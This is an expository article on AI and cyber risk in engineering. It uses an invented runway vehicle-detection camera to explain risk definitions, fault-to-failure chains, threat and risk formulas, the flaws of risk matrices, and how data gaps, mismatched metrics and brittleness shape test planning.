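# AI risk in engineering terms: how it is defined, where it overlaps with cyber risk, and how it shapes test planning

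## What AI-enabled systems, cyber risk and testing are

An AI-enabled system combines software, hardware and people, and uses AI for at least one function. In engineering, AI risk means the harms that such a system's behaviour could cause or worsen, together with their likelihood and severity. Because the system runs on computers and networks, it also carries cyber risk, which means the harms that could result from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and computer systems, together with their likelihood and severity. Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and using the results to judge what it can do and what risks it carries.

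### A camera on a runway

One invented system serves as the example throughout. No airport runs it, and the numbers attached to it are invented too.

An airport uses a camera system mainly to prevent aircraft from landing on a runway with a truck on it. A fixed camera overlooks the runway, and the airport's network carries the video to a computer in the tower building. There, a trained detector processes each frame and outputs a box and a score for every vehicle it finds. When a score passes a set level, an alert screen in the control tower sounds a tone and shows the vehicle's position. The system gives no orders. A controller, the person who clears aircraft to land and take off, reads the alert, looks out of the window and decides whether to send an approaching aircraft around for another try.

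### Learned components and written software

Of the parts just described, only the detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a programmer. A programmer could try to write a vehicle detector by hand, with rules that might count as a vehicle any patch that is longer than two metres, brighter than the tarmac and moving. Fog, shadows and a parked mower would make many such rules fail, but an engineer can read each rule and, after a missed truck, find the line at fault.

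To train a detector instead, developers collect thousands of runway images and people mark the vehicles in them. For each image, a training program runs the detector, compares its output with the marks and adjusts the detector's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error slightly. Models that process images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the United States Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A single parameter generally has no plain meaning in terms of the task, so nobody can trace the missed truck to one of them.

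In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) wrote that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. By contrast, much of the confidence engineers place in ordinary software rests on the assumption that careful design and coding determine its behaviour. Khlaaf concluded that techniques such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) do not carry over to learned models, or at least not yet. The Pentagon's guidebook is somewhat more hopeful, stating that formal methods can in some cases put bounds on a trained model's worst errors.

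Many AI systems involve no learning. Expert systems, which follow hand-written if-then rules, and conventional grammar checkers count as AI in the older sense, but the Department of Defense treats them as "just software" for testing purposes. The new difficulties come almost entirely from AI whose behavior is learned.

### Why the whole system is the unit

Testing only the detector, the novel part of the system, produces a convenient score but doesn't show what its misses mean for an aircraft. That also depends on the camera, the light, the rule that turns the detector's output into alerts and the person in the tower. Suppose the detector misses a vehicle in one frame out of 200. If the misses fall at random and the camera delivers ten frames a second, each miss delays the alert by about a tenth of a second, which nobody notices. If the misses cluster on one dark green truck at dusk, that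 truck can stand on the runway for minutes without an alert, even though the detector's score is the same.

A human controller who has had forty false alarms since breakfast may start ignoring the alarms, while one who has had none for a year may stop checking for problems independently. Testers call this automation bias, a tendency to consistently overestimate or underestimate how dependable an automated system is. Ordinary code around the model can also cause harm. Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error involving a "not a number" value caused uncontrolled acceleration.

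Engineers call a system's behaviour emergent when it is coherent but could not readily be predicted from the system's parts. The guidebook's example is a conversation over a line with a delay, where both people start speaking at once, stop at once and start again. Neither speaker is at fault, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

United States defence rules therefore cover more than the model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines such a system as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. The definition does not mention people, but the manual's procedures require testers to evaluate the model together with the other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. Cybersecurity testing is just as broad. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD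 Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), an operational test of cybersecurity must include representative users, and it may extend to maintainers, the help desk, training and any other system that exchanges information with the one under test.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. The runway system loses it if a stranger copies the stored video and uses it to work out when the perimeter patrol passes. Integrity means that the information stays correct and that nobody alters it without permission. The system loses it if an intruder replaces the live picture with a recording of an empty runway, which the detector then processes correctly even though the picture is false. Availability means that information and machines are there when people need them. The system loses it if a network switch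 breaks or an attacker floods the network until frames arrive too late to be useful. On a badly designed alert screen, nobody would notice this loss, because neither a dead feed nor an empty runway triggers an alert.

Accidents and attacks can damage the same property of a system but require different defences. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message between two people, and the same reasoning applies to the runway video. The camera can use a public formula to calculate a short number from each frame, called a checksum, and send it with the frame. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals that noise on the line has corrupted the frame. The checksum doesn't protect against an intruder, who can alter the frame and recalculate the number to match. A message authentication code does, because its calculation includes a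 secret key that the intruder doesn't have. Both designs would pass a test that injects random noise, and only a tester who acts as an intruder would discover that the checksum can be defeated.

The system can fail even when all three properties hold. The detector can miss the green truck even though the image is genuine, the network is working, and no one has read data without authorization.

### What testing produces

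*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of practice in the United States Department of the Air Force (DAF), uses "testing" to mean collecting data and "evaluation" to mean comparing expected with actual performance to support a decision. The Pentagon's guidebook lists four purposes of developmental testing: describing performance, describing risk, informing the engineers, and informing the managers who run the purchase. For the runway camera, the results might include the share of vehicles detected in rain, a list of the conditions in which detection drops sharply, the discovery that the camera mast shakes in a crosswind, and advice to delay the purchase until the mast is fixed.

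Developmental testing finds and fixes problems during design and checks the system against its technical specification. A test team drives a truck onto the runway at night, measures the time until the tone sounds and compares it with the three seconds in the contract. In operational testing, real users try the system in realistic conditions, before or after fielding, to see whether they can do their job with it. Controllers work an ordinary shift, with the radio going, while trucks appear unexpectedly. The system can pass the developmental test and fail the operational one, for instance if the tone sounds after two seconds but the controller is talking to a pilot and doesn't hear it.

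The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft separate. A design that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went into service. The National Academies committee judged that this division had worked well for most weapon systems over some 70 years but fails for AI, because operating conditions shift and developers must keep retraining the model to follow them. For example, if a detector was trained and tested in summer and developers then retrain it with snow images, the summer test results describe a component that is no longer installed. Retraining on the same images would also make the old results less applicable to some degree, because training involves chance. The Department of Defense manual warns that repeated runs on the same data can produce different models.

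Test results for learned components can also mislead, because a detector may score well on its training images and poorly on everything else. The manual therefore separates four datasets. Developers fit the model to training data, use validation data to tune the training process, and share a test set with the testers so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent set secret, because developers who can see it will tend to fit the model to it, whether or not they mean to. This set shares no items with the other three and should include conditions unlike those in training.

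### Why nobody can test every input

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10<sup>24,082</sup> forms. Most of them are meaningless speckle, so a team might test only scenes that could occur. But 20 kinds of vehicle, 50 positions, 12 kinds of weather, 24 hours of the day and 10 levels of dirt on the lens still make 2.88 million combinations. Staging each one for a minute on a closed runway would take 2,000 days without a break.

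Engineers test chosen points rather than every condition, and assume that behaviour between those points lies between the results. For most physical machines this is reasonable. An aircraft that handles well at two nearby speeds will usually handle well at the speed halfway between them, and where that assumption fails, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers can use physics to predict the failure. With many learned components, as the guidebook explains, small changes in the input can produce sudden large changes in the output, and in most cases no theory predicts where. These changes can occur in the middle of the operating range as well as at its edges. A detector that finds the truck at 400 metres and at 500 may miss it at 450, so a tester who assumes it works at the distances in between will overestimate how predictable the system is.

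Test planners therefore need to investigate average and worst performance separately, and to deliberately look for failures when investigating the worst. Even this search will miss some unexpected behavior. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

### Three lists for one system

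If testers can only check a sample of cases, someone has to decide which failures matter most. Three professions can do this for the runway camera, but they define the same terms differently.

Safety engineers have the most settled vocabulary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In security work, Khlaaf explains, a threat is an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, have borrowed from both fields. Feakins and colleagues observe that what these writers call a "threat model" appears to correspond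 to a hazardous event in Guide 51. To a security engineer, the phrase means an account of attackers and how they could get in.

The meaning of "safety" also varies. Khlaaf objects that AI developers often equate it with a system doing what its makers intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the system can cause when it works as intended. For example, a detector that correctly reports every vehicle, including mowers on the grass beside the runway, may meet its specification but produce so many alerts that operators miss the important one.

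Sources differ on where safety ends and security begins. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, treating accidents as safety matters and attacks as security matters. If lightning destroys a network switch, Khlaaf's definition makes it a security matter because the surroundings harmed the system, while Lin and colleagues' definition makes it a safety matter because nobody intended the harm. A safety engineer using the first definition and a security engineer using the second could therefore each leave the problem to the other.

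Each profession describes the runway camera's risks differently. The safety engineer lists "aircraft lands on occupied runway" and asks for failure rates. The security engineer lists "intruder alters video feed" and asks for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. The AI developer lists "lower detection rate at night" and asks for a score on held-back images. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to give safety and security separate names in Chinese, where one word commonly covers both, includes a table showing this split between safety and security engineering, in both methods and evidence. One weakness of the developer's entry is that it doesn't mention aircraft. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly criticises evaluations of what AI models can do for not identifying hazards specific to a context, in the sense safety engineering requires.

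Suppose an intruder dims the video slightly at dusk, the detector loses the green truck, and a controller who has come to rely on the screen does not look outside. Each list covers part of this accident, but none of the requested tests would recreate it. Institutions can leave the same gap. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook covers testing of AI-enabled systems at length but leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a forthcoming edition of another guidebook.

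Part of the problem is just that safety engineers, security engineers and developers use different terms. Khlaaf suggests treating a threat as one kind of hazard, which would let the security engineer's entries go on the safety engineer's list, and a shared glossary would help the developers contribute to it. Neither step would settle how to divide the testing time. Failure rates, blocked attack paths and accuracy scores are in different units, so someone choosing between an evening with controllers in the tower and a week of attempted break-ins needs a way to compare them.

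## How engineers define risk and break it into parts

Most engineering definitions of risk are based on the amount of harm and the chance that it will happen. Engineers can compare failure rates, blocked attack paths and accuracy scores by converting each into these two quantities. The definitions differ on which harms count and on what to do when nobody can measure the chance, as is usual when the cause is an attacker.

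### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers forms a triplet, which consists of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the full set of triplets:

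R = {(s<sub>i</sub>, p<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the runway camera, one triplet might be "the detector mistakes a shadow for a van and the controller sends an aircraft around; 400 times a year; $5,000 in fuel and delay". Another might be "an aircraft hits an undetected truck; 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years; $50 million". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advised analysts to start by writing down the scenario in which everything goes as planned. That helps here because the scenario includes a step, "the controller hears the tone and looks out of the window", that can fail but that a list of detector errors would omit.

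Many engineers shorten the definition to probability times consequence. For a single scenario, this product is the expected loss, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, expresses in euros per year. Expected losses are easy to add and compare, but they can hide important differences between risks. Both triplets above come to $2 million a year, yet an airport would not treat them alike. It can budget for needless go-arounds every year, whereas a collision is rare and may kill people. Kaplan and Garrick found the product misleading for this reason and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

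They proposed a curve instead. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the likelihoods of all the scenarios at least that bad. With only the two triplets above, the curve is at 400.04 events a year for damage of $5,000 or more and drops to 0.04 for damage of $50 million or more. The analyst can still calculate the total expected loss ($4 million a year), but the curve also shows how much of it comes from rare disasters.

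Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, objected that nobody can list every scenario and said they would never trust such an analysis, however careful it was. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the list is always incomplete, but replied that the list for any alternative to building reactors would be incomplete too. They also added a last entry, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. The evidence about its likelihood is that no such event has happened yet, since analysts would have listed any that had.

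That evidence is stronger when it comes from more years of comparable operation. Similar turbines in similar plants may have hundreds of years of operation combined. A runway detector that developers retrain every winter has run for less than a year with its current parameters, so an analyst should usually allow more for "other" with a learned component than with a turbine.

### Harm and objectives

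Safety engineers restrict the consequences to harm. The current edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The probability has three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the runway example, these are how often a vehicle crosses in fog, how often the detector misses it, and how often the controller and the pilot fail to notice in time. Each part may need its own test. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A safe product can therefore still carry residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place.

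This idea of harm is narrow. If a stranger copies the runway video, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so no harm in the guide's sense has happened yet. The airport's security officer would still call it a serious incident. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), the general standard for managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. Keeping the video private can be an objective, so under this definition the theft counts at once.

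Kaplan and Garrick used "risk" only where a loss is possible. In their example, an heir who doesn't know whether a relative has left $1 million or $2 million is uncertain but faces no risk, although the heir does face one by ISO's definition.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider ISO 31000 less suitable than Guide 51 for advanced AI. They note that many experts reject the inclusion of good outcomes in its definition of risk, but their main objection is that the standard concerns an organisation's own risks, while AI can harm people far outside the organisation that developed it. For example, an airport whose only stated objectives were punctuality and low cost might give a passenger's injury no more weight than the resulting lawsuit. ISO has accepted that safety needs separate treatment, and its older risk vocabulary,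 published in Britain as BSI's *PD ISO/IEC Guide 73:2002* (2002), names Guide 51 as the text to use for safety.

The two best-known frameworks for AI differ on whether risk includes good outcomes. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the United States standards institute that is now under revision, follows ISO 31000 in including them. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. In a draft, NIST explained that it wanted a broader view of risk than the chance of something bad happening.

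Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. The wording is almost identical to Guide 51's, but the Act covers more kinds of harm, from injuries to infringements of fundamental rights. A camera that also recorded how long each baggage handler rested could create a risk under the Act without endangering anyone's health.

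Manufacturers are supposed to get the details from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write to accompany the Act. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the deadline for these standards has passed and the set is still incomplete. They also warn that the standards' definitions may not fully match the Act's. They regard ISO 31000 as one of the strong candidates among existing standards. A manufacturer could therefore end up using a procedure designed around its own objectives to answer a legal question about harm to other people.

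### From fault to failure

These definitions don't describe how a scenario unfolds inside a machine. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, sets out a chain from fault to error to failure that engineers can use for this. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input activates it, and an error may never cause a failure if another part of the system corrects it first.

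Suppose the training images included almost no dark vehicles in fog. This gap is a fault, and it lies dormant until a dark green truck on the runway activates it one foggy morning. The computer's record of vehicles on the runway then omits the truck, which is an error. When no tone sounds, the camera system has failed. This failure acts as a fault in the larger system around the camera. It leads the controller to believe that the runway is empty, which is an error in the state of the tower, and to clear an aircraft to land.

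An attack goes through the same stages. The receiving computer has a design fault because it accepts any frame whose checksum matches. Avizienis and colleagues call this a vulnerability because it is an internal fault that lets an external fault cause damage. The external fault here is the recording of an empty runway that an intruder feeds into the network. The error is again a missing truck and the failure a missing tone.

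This scheme classifies faults by several properties, including whether they are malicious, whether they arose during development or in use, and whether nature or a person caused them. An engineer can therefore put the lightning strike, the poor training set and the intruder into one analysis without first deciding whether lightning is a safety or security problem. The analysis also shows which controls help against more than one cause. A vehicle sensor buried in the runway could detect the truck in both stories, as long as the intruder cannot reach the sensor too. Other controls are narrower, such as a message authentication code, which helps only against the intruder, or more training images, which help only in the fog.

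With a learned component, engineers usually have to guess the first link in the chain, because nobody can trace the missed truck to a particular parameter. To check whether the training data had too few fog images, for example, an engineer has to add some, retrain the detector and test it again.

The terms also cause confusion. In the vocabulary standard that Khlaaf follows, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes first. Kaplan proposed, half-jokingly, that half of the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. He had some grounds for this, since a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis had worked for four years on a definition of "risk" and then given up.

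### Two ways to lose $2 million a year

If each step in a chain has a known chance of leading to the next, multiplying the chances gives the rate of accidents. Suppose vehicles cross the runway in fog 200 times a year, the detector misses 2% of them, and 1% of the misses end in a collision that costs $50 million:

200 × 0.02 × 0.01 × $50 million = $2 million a year

For attacks, security analysts often use a product of their own: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. In this formula "threat" stands for how often someone attempts an attack, "vulnerability" for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and "consequence" for the loss if it does. Suppose there are 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade, and 40% of them cause the same collision:

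0.1 × 0.4 × $50 million = $2 million a year

Both have the same expected loss and the same collision rate, 0.04 a year. The curve that Kaplan and Garrick proposed would also look the same for both, but the evidence behind the numbers is very different.

| Number | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|
| 200 crossings in fog a year | Weather and traffic records |
| 2% missed | Staged crossings on a closed runway |
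| 1% of misses end in a collision | Traffic records, simulator sessions with controllers |
| 40% of attempts succeed | Authorised break-ins, with the landing simulated |
| 0.1 attempts a year | Judgement |

A test team can measure the 2% miss rate directly. If it drives vehicles across the runway in fog 500 times and the detector misses ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 1.1% to 3.6%. The expected loss is then between $1.1 million and $3.6 million a year, provided the other numbers are right and the test fog resembles the fog on ordinary working days.

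Penetration testers can estimate the 40% in a similar way, though less precisely. If eight of their 20 attempts succeed, the range is 22% to 61%, and it applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers. Their tests can't be used to estimate the 0.1, because the airport pays them to attack and the number of attempts they make doesn't indicate how many anyone else will make.

### Estimating how often someone will attack

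Kaplan and Garrick would have quantified a risk even when data was lacking. They distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures how confident someone should be given the evidence. They argued that an analyst without data has to use probability. When the frequency is unknown, the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values.

Suppose the airport has used the camera for ten years without an attempted attack. An analyst might start by treating all attack rates as equally plausible and then apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For an attack rate of λ a year, the resulting curve is:

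p(λ | no attempts in 10 years) = 10e<sup>−10λ</sup>

The average of this curve is 0.1 attempts a year, the number used in the calculation above. But the middle 90% of the curve runs from about 0.005 to 0.3, which gives an expected loss from $0.1 million to $6 million. The top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with about three times for the fog. A different starting assumption would also have produced a different curve.

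Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, separate uncertainty due to random variation, which study cannot remove, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. They suggest expressing the second kind as a range of probabilities. AI evaluators seldom do this. In the studies of hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Touzet and colleagues similarly object that many developers stop at testing what AI models can do, although a capability score is an input to a risk calculation.

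The curve for the attack rate also assumes that the rate stays constant. If a researcher announced at a conference that this model of camera relies on a checksum, attempts might rise to two a year and the expected loss to $40 million, even though the camera, the detector and the test results had not changed. The frequency of fog, by contrast, does not depend on how well the detector handles it.

Kaplan and Garrick came close to this problem with a story about a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching into it carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk depends on what the observer knows. Attackers know about the danger because they created it, so an estimate based only on the airport's knowledge can be badly wrong during an attack.

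### Cox's case against the security product

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula more generally in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), a paper on terrorist attacks on American infrastructure. One of his objections was that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose the airport's network is well protected for half the year, when 10% of attacks would succeed, and badly protected for the other half, when 70% would. Using the average of 40%, the formula gives an expected loss of $2 million. But an intruder who can tell the difference will wait for the bad half, which raises the expected loss to 0.1 × 0.7 × $50 million, or $3.5 million.

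Cox also argued that the formula's scores are a poor guide to where to spend money, because attackers respond to defences. If the airport has two such cameras on two runways, each with an expected loss of $2 million a year, the formula implies that making one impossible to attack saves $2 million a year. But if everyone who would have attacked that camera attacks the other instead, the airport saves nothing.

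His most basic objection was to asking experts for the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions, since the opponent will decide partly based on what the defender does. He recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off. This deals with the second camera, but the analyst has to assume what attackers want and know, and an airport may have no better evidence about that than about the attack rate.

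Kaplan and Garrick held that nobody can judge a risk acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Some of these decisions depend very little on the rate of attempted attacks. Suppose a message authentication code costs $50,000 a year and reduces the success rate of attacks from 40% to 5%. It pays for itself if there is more than one attempt every 350 years. The airport's managers can therefore agree that it is worth the money even if they disagree about whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.3 attempts a year, although Cox's point about attackers moving elsewhere still applies.

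### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell gives a rating such as "low" or "high". The United States military had a version in its safety standards by 1984. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen reported in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that 61% of cybersecurity professionals used some form of matrix.

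The categories can be very broad. In an example from Khlaaf, a language model produces biased text, a hazard rated "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood. "Occasional" covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten, so two equally severe hazards could have the same rating even if one was almost a hundred times as likely as the other.

A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might count a hazard as likely if it happens at least 0.1 times a year and severe if it costs at least $10 million, then rate it "high" if it is both, "medium" if it is only one and "low" if it is neither. A collision between a taxiing aircraft and a fuel truck that happens 0.09 times a year and costs $9 million would be rated "low". Damage to a parked aircraft's wingtip that happens 0.11 times a year and costs $1 million would be rated "medium". Yet the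 expected loss from the collision is $810,000 a year, more than seven times the $110,000 from the wingtip damage.

In another article from 2008, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They do worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, and decisions based on them can then be worse than random. The runway fits this pattern because needless go-arounds are frequent and collisions are rare. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) that a matrix's ranking of hazards also depends on arbitrary design choices, such as the width of the categories.

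Some users number the categories from one to five and multiply the numbers to get a score, which introduces another error. Suppose each step up on either scale is a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, and a hazard with 3 on both scales scores 9, but their expected losses are the same. On scales like these, adding the numbers avoids the error, since both hazards then score 6.

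People who still use risk matrices generally defend them as an aid to ranking and discussion. Julian Talbot's *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* presented the matrix as a simple way to make risks visible and help managers decide. The American Petroleum Institute's security risk standard, which appears on IADC's drilling glossary page *Risk Owner*, describes it as a tool for ranking and displaying the components of risk. The British government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks, often without precise probabilities. As Touzet and colleagues point out, the science of measuring AI is also underdeveloped, which partly explains why many organisations settle for descriptive categories.

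This defence works for a rough first sort. Cox himself set out conditions under which every hazard in a matrix's top category is worse than every hazard in its bottom one. The simple matrix above meets them, because any hazard it rates "high" costs at least $1 million a year and any hazard it rates "low" costs less. Its "medium" category can contain risks of almost any size, including both of the $2 million runway risks. After the conference talk, attacks would cause 0.8 collisions a year and the intruder's rating would change to "high". The airport could not have told from the original matrix that the intruder's rating was so much less stable than the one for fog.

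## AI failures that need no attacker

The runway detector can miss a truck in fog even when no one attacks it. The cause may date from when developers collected the training images, or it may have built up over years as the lens got dirty and controllers stopped looking out of the window.

An appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) lists risks that are new in AI systems or greater than in ordinary software. Many of them concern data. The data behind a system may not represent the setting in which people use it, there may be no correct answer to train towards, and a dataset that was once suitable may become outdated. Other risks come from size and opacity. Many systems contain billions or even trillions of decision points, and engineers find it hard to predict how large pre-trained models will fail or to reproduce their results. A change during training, intended or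 not, may fundamentally alter performance. Testing standards are also underdeveloped, and engineers often struggle to decide what to test.

NIST does not rank these risks or estimate how often they cause harm, and their importance varies by system. A detector that does one job on one runway is unlikely to develop unexpected abilities as a large language model can, but all the data risks on the list apply to it.

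The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook borrows three steps from NIST's framework for describing risk. Testers map the hazards and work out how the model's scores relate to mission success. They then measure what the system can and cannot do, and report the results so that managers can weigh risk against benefit. The guidebook names four technical risks to explore this way: the chosen technique may be unable to meet all its goals at once, people may be unable to work with it, small changes in input may disrupt it, and it may perform poorly when conditions vary.

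### Unsuitable data and wrong labels

Training images can be too few, too similar or mislabeled. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose the people who label the runway images keep overlooking yellow mowers against dry grass. The training program will then count any box the detector draws around such a mower as an error. If the same people labeled the test images, a detector that ignores these mowers can get a perfect score, while one that finds them loses points for false alarms. A tester would discover the fault only by checking the labels against the images or by testing the detector with a real mower on the runway.

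The Department of Defense distinguishes between verifying and validating data. Verification means checking whether the data are fit for training at all, for example whether the labels are correct, while validation means checking whether they suit the mission. Ten thousand correctly labeled images taken in July could pass verification but fail validation if the mission is at an airport with snowy winters. The department's guidebook also recommends data cards, short documents that record where the data came from, why they were collected and what their known limits are. Testers can use these to decide where to look for gaps.

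The number of training examples in a category only partly predicts how well a detector will recognise it. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 road images that contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1 with average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. On new images in clear daylight, their best detector scored 0.83 for cars and 0.62 for buses. But it scored 0.64 for people, even though the training images contained six times as many people as buses. Adding training examples may therefore not be enough to fix a weak category.

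### A metric that does not match the task

Training also needs a goal, usually a number that the training program is designed to improve. The Department of Defense shows how this can go wrong with a hypothetical detector that regularly samples the air for signs of a chemical attack. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will heavily penalise missed attacks. The detector will then tend to raise more false alarms, perhaps too many for it to be usable on a real mission.

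As a hypothetical example, suppose the detector takes a sample every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Version A detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean samples. Version B detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. Version A does better under the contract, but its false alarms send troops into protective suits almost three times a day, compared with about once a week for Version B. If the troops end up obeying half of Version A's alarms and nearly all of Version B's, Version A protects them in about 50% of attacks and Version B in almost 90%.

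Version A would pass a test against its contract. The problem would appear only in trials with troops, so the guidebook tells testers to find out early what the developers are trying to maximise and what the contractor gets paid for.

A contract can reward both detection and a low rate of false alarms, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, and developers may choose differently from commanders. The guidebook suggests training several versions with different penalties and plotting detection against false alarms. The best choice for the mission may not be at the sharpest bend in the resulting curve, even though that point looks like the best compromise. A unit that can check an alarm in a minute with a second instrument can accept more false alarms than one that has to stop work for an hour.

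Averages cause a similar problem in models that output a number. Suppose one system's estimate of a truck's position is wrong by 1 metre in 999 frames and by 100 metres in the thousandth, while another's is always wrong by 4 metres. Developers often compare such models by mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which is about 11 for the first and 16 for the second. The first system scores better, even though once in 1,000 frames it may place a truck on the grass when the truck is on the runway. Developers can train a model to avoid extreme errors if they accept a somewhat larger average error, but someone who knows the mission has to tell them which errors are unacceptable.

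### Brittleness

Many learned components react sharply to small changes in input, a tendency engineers call brittleness. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates this kind of instability with a light that is green when a value is above 50% and red otherwise. If the value hovers around 50%, the light flickers.

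The runway alert could flicker in the same way if the tone sounded whenever the detector's score was above 0.5. Engineers can prevent this by starting the tone at 0.6 and stopping it only when the score falls below 0.4, a technique called hysteresis. This works for a score that wanders between 0.49 and 0.51, but not if a shadow across the truck cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.1. The National Academies committee warned that even a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to a person, can cause a model to make errors. Such changes can occur by chance, although attackers can also search for them.

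A tester would see brittleness as results that don't repeat. A detector might find a truck on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, on the same route at the same hour, because no two frames match pixel for pixel. Testers can measure brittleness directly by running the model on slightly altered copies of typical images and comparing the outputs. This test covers only the model, but the whole system may tolerate a detector that misses a truck in single frames.

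Brittleness is one reason the Department of Defense wants separate measurements of average and worst performance. The errors of many learned components don't follow a predictable statistical distribution, and performance may not decline gradually as conditions get harder. Engineers often summarise a machine's reliability as the mean time between failures. This works less well for software, which doesn't wear out, and for learned components, whose errors are unpredictable in timing and size.

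### Conditions unlike the training data

Mahin and colleagues trained their five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. Scores fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain and 16–24% in snow, but by at most 3% in fog.

The detector that performed best in clear daylight scored 0.68 there and averaged 0.51 across the other four conditions, but it scored only 0.32 at night and 0.06 for trucks at night. The truck figure is very rough because it is based on just 22 trucks, but a buyer who saw only the 0.51 average would not know to investigate it.

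The study can't fully separate the effect of weather from other differences. The clear images came from one collection and the bad-weather images from another, so the roads and cameras may have differed too. All five detectors scored higher for buses in fog than in clear daylight, but the fog images contained only 23 buses, which may have been easier to spot.

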